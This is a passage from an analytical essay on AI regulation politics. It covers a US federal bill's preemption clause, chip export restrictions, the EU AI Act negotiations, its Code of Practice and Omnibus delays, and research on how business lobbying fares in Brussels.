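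Under the original bill, a 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would replace every state's deadline. If the federal rule were only a minimum standard, it would replace a state's 15-day deadline, but a state with a 24-hour deadline could keep it. Harder cases would end up in court, such as a state law with a shorter deadline that covers fewer companies.

The same legislator changed the bill's most disputed clause within about two weeks of an election. In that election, Democrats had won a majority of governorships and full control of six more states, so they had more to lose by giving up state laws and less need to trade them away. Neither the industry's wishes nor the polls had changed that quickly. The election strengthened Democrats' position, although few voters can have had preemption in mind. Ads attacking preemption had also targeted Trahan, so pressure from safety groups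 may have contributed.

The revision makes the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House but harder to turn into law. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need four Republican senators to end debate, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. A federal floor offers Republicans little, because a company that has to meet the strictest state's rules gains almost nothing when Congress removes the weaker ones.

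National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings first, little chance of preemption and possible gridlock until the 2028 elections, but says Republicans' losses could make the administration more willing to compromise. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto threat because it makes a lighter bill more likely. On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption, which core ideas belonged in a final bill, or whether the Senate should create a new AI committee.

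Congress was closer to acting on chips. In November, several stalled bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China were revived by a counterintelligence scandal involving Huang and by Trump's successful pressure on Nvidia's board to reinstate him as chief executive. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions to the year-end defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Those restrictions would apply to Nvidia and other chip sellers, but would not add any safety duty for the companies that train frontier models.

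## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union imposed duties on frontier developers before any American state did, without anything like the super PACs that spent millions on the US midterms. France bars companies from donating to parties or candidates, and European commissioners don't run for election. Companies do lobby the EU heavily. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million trying to influence its technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, published by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates corporations. European governments, like American ones, also depend on private investment. The EU is therefore a useful test of how companies fare when they can lobby officials but can do much less to punish them at elections.

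The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then have to agree on a text, which they usually negotiate in private.

### Three governments against rules for models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal's heaviest duties applied to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, according to the law firm White & Case.

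On November 9, with negotiations well advanced, France, Germany and Italy turned against any regulation of these models. Tech Policy Press reported that Parliament's side ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments then circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe. They would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that at one point he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most.

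Two start-ups had a large influence on the change. Fortune (2023) reported that Germany's government was promoting Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. The company met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications but not models, and the government took the same position. Mistral, in France, had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister with access to President Macron. O had called for more regulation when he was a minister in 2022.

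This is good evidence of access, but the governments also had their own reasons to listen. In April 2023 an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended that the ministry become more visible on AI because of the media coverage. Officials who wanted a national AI champion would also have needed little persuading to protect it.

The three governments also came close to having enough votes to stop the Act. A law needs a qualified majority to pass the Council, which means the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population and needed only one more government to block the Act. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that there was no prospect of a qualified majority for rules on AI models.

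### What each side got in December 2023

Parliament still got binding rules. After more than 37 hours of talks, negotiators agreed that developers of models with "systemic risk" would have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models against attack. The three governments had wanted codes of conduct to replace such rules, but under the agreement the codes would help developers comply with them. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

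Corporate Europe Observatory called the same deal a victory for the companies. Negotiators had deleted most of the binding duties in Parliament's version, including checks on fundamental rights, and left only transparency rules for most models. The stricter duties started at 10^25 training operations, a threshold the group said only OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder was satisfied too.

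Each account is right about part of the outcome. The start-ups failed to keep binding model rules out of the Act, but the threshold initially spared them the heaviest duties. Corporate Europe Observatory reports a suspicion that Mistral had done the American companies' "dirty work", because Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral two months after the deal. If so, Microsoft gained little, since the only model above the threshold belonged to its main AI partner, OpenAI.

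Parliament was the institution that insisted on the rules, even though, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, 66% of its members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Access to politicians therefore doesn't explain why Parliament held firm.

A trade may better explain why governments that disliked the model rules accepted them. Agence Europe reported that the Council had the upper hand in the second half of the talks, when it won exemptions for military AI and for some police use of live facial recognition. Governments that wanted those exemptions had a reason to accept the model rules. Nobody has shown that negotiators explicitly exchanged one for the other, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

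### The Code of Practice

The Commission asked independent experts to turn the Act's broad duties into specific measures through a Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of the most capable models need the safety chapter, which asks them to do the following:

- Write a safety framework that sets out in advance how much risk is too much.
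- Assess at least four risks before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.
- Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, explaining why its risks are acceptable.
- Have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one with an established safety record or a genuine search finds no suitable evaluator.
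- Report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These evaluators test the model itself, unlike Illinois's auditors. CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require third-party evaluations, so the experts asked for more here than the legislators did.

They also retreated on some points. The second draft, in December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer had to assess, and the third, in March 2025, made it optional. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final version requires developers to consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for other systemic risks, but discrimination never returned to the compulsory list. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, blamed lobbying, saying that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according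 to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had called the Code unworkable, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

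The signatures are weak evidence that developers wanted these rules. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and a company that refuses has to prove that it complies in another way. Mistral agreed to sign within days of joining a public call to postpone the duties. But xAI's choice shows that a company could reject the rest of the Code and still find the safety chapter acceptable.

### What the Omnibus postponed

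On July 3, 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral publicly called for a two-year pause. It would cover both the model duties due that August and the high-risk duties due a year later, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Poland and the Czech Republic had also asked for a delay, IAPP reported. A Commission spokesperson replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause."

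In November the Commission proposed a pause after all, but only for the high-risk duties. Its Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July 2026.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
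| Duties on high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | December 2026 |

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, while California caps each violation at $1 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This power to suspend is the heaviest of the six kinds of duty, although the Act doesn't require developers to build a shutdown mechanism, which SB 1047 would have required. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

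### Why frontier developers got no delay

The high-risk rules were officially delayed because companies didn't yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had said in June 2025 it was open to a pause if such tools weren't ready. Model developers did have the Code, so this explanation is fairly convincing. But it doesn't fully explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the model duties weren't, because the Code appeared only three weeks before the model duties took effect.

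Timing also mattered, because by November 2025 developers had been under the model duties for three months and most of the leading ones had signed the Code. The original law had also barred the Commission from fining anyone under these rules for the first year.

The duties also fall on different companies. High-risk rules affect banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers in every member state, while the heaviest model duties affect a few developers, most of them American. In the Omnibus talks, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pushed for lighter rules for industrial AI against his coalition partner's wishes, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. The final law took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. No government leader campaigned as visibly for OpenAI or Google. Officials may have given relief to the companies with the most political support in European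 capitals, though this is an inference from who benefited.

That outcome fits poorly with Olson's argument, under which a handful of developers should have organised more easily than thousands of manufacturers and banks. But national governments spoke for the larger group.

### When business loses in Brussels

The AI Act was not unusual in passing despite business resistance. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examines 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed everyone's position on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", where policy would have ended up without a new law. The data cover 1,043 positions taken by 461 companies and groups.

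An actor with position *x* succeeds to the extent that the outcome *O* is closer to that position than the reversion point *R* is:

success = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

In a dispute over tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no change (0), which was also the reversion point, and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The outcome was 75, so the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75 and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = +75.

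Across all the issues, business averaged −1.8 and citizen groups +25.2. Citizen groups gained ground 65% of the time and business 39%. Business did better where there was little conflict (+9.6) than where there was a lot (−8.7), as Schattschneider would have expected. It also did much better when Parliament had only a consultative role. Business trailed citizen groups whether or not companies agreed with each other, and the gap was somewhat larger when they did, which is consistent with Smith's findings on Congress.

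Defending current policy is harder in Brussels than in Washington. In the American studies, people defending the status quo usually kept it. In Brussels, 108 of the 125 proposals introduced in 2008 had become law by the time of the study, partly because the Commission avoids proposing laws it expects to fail. A company that opposes a proposal there usually cannot prevent the change and can realistically only make it smaller.

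This scoring makes business look less successful than it was. A company that wants no change can never score above zero, even if it talks legislators out of most of a proposal. Dür and colleagues found the same pattern after dropping such cases, so the scoring isn't the whole explanation. They also caution that success isn't the same as influence. Their study starts only once the Commission has made a proposal, so it misses any ideas that companies had already blocked. Nearly all the proposals had also been covered in newspapers, so the study leaves out the least publicized policymaking. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, concludes, more modestly, that business is "no more influential than other interests".

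### Who decided in Europe

The Commission's position predicts what happened after 2023 better than the companies' requests do. Executives asked for a pause in two sets of duties and got only the pause that the Commission chose to propose. Once the model duties were law, delaying them required new legislation, so status quo bias worked against the developers.

That favours the elite explanation, specifically the policy elite of officials who control the agenda. The Code supports it too, since experts wrote outside evaluation into the safety chapter although the Act hadn't required it. But the leading developers later signed that chapter, and many already let outsiders test some of their models, so it isn't clear that experts imposed something the industry opposed.

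The claim that united business gets its way fits the EU case poorly. The weaker claim that only duties most developers can tolerate will survive fits better, because nearly all the leading developers accepted the safety chapter. As in the American states, business also had more influence over what the law covered than over whether it passed.

Little direct evidence supports the voter explanation. ChatGPT had made AI prominent by the time Parliament wrote its model rules, a year before European elections, and members may have wanted to show that they had acted. The new ban on sexual images fits the explanation better, because it addresses a harm that any voter can understand and legislators added it to a law otherwise meant to lighten the burden on companies.

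None of this yet shows that the Commission will impose a burden that a leading developer refuses to accept. The most likely test is Meta, which is bound by the Act but never agreed to the Code. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model, upheld over the company's objections, would be much stronger evidence against the business view than the Act's passage is.
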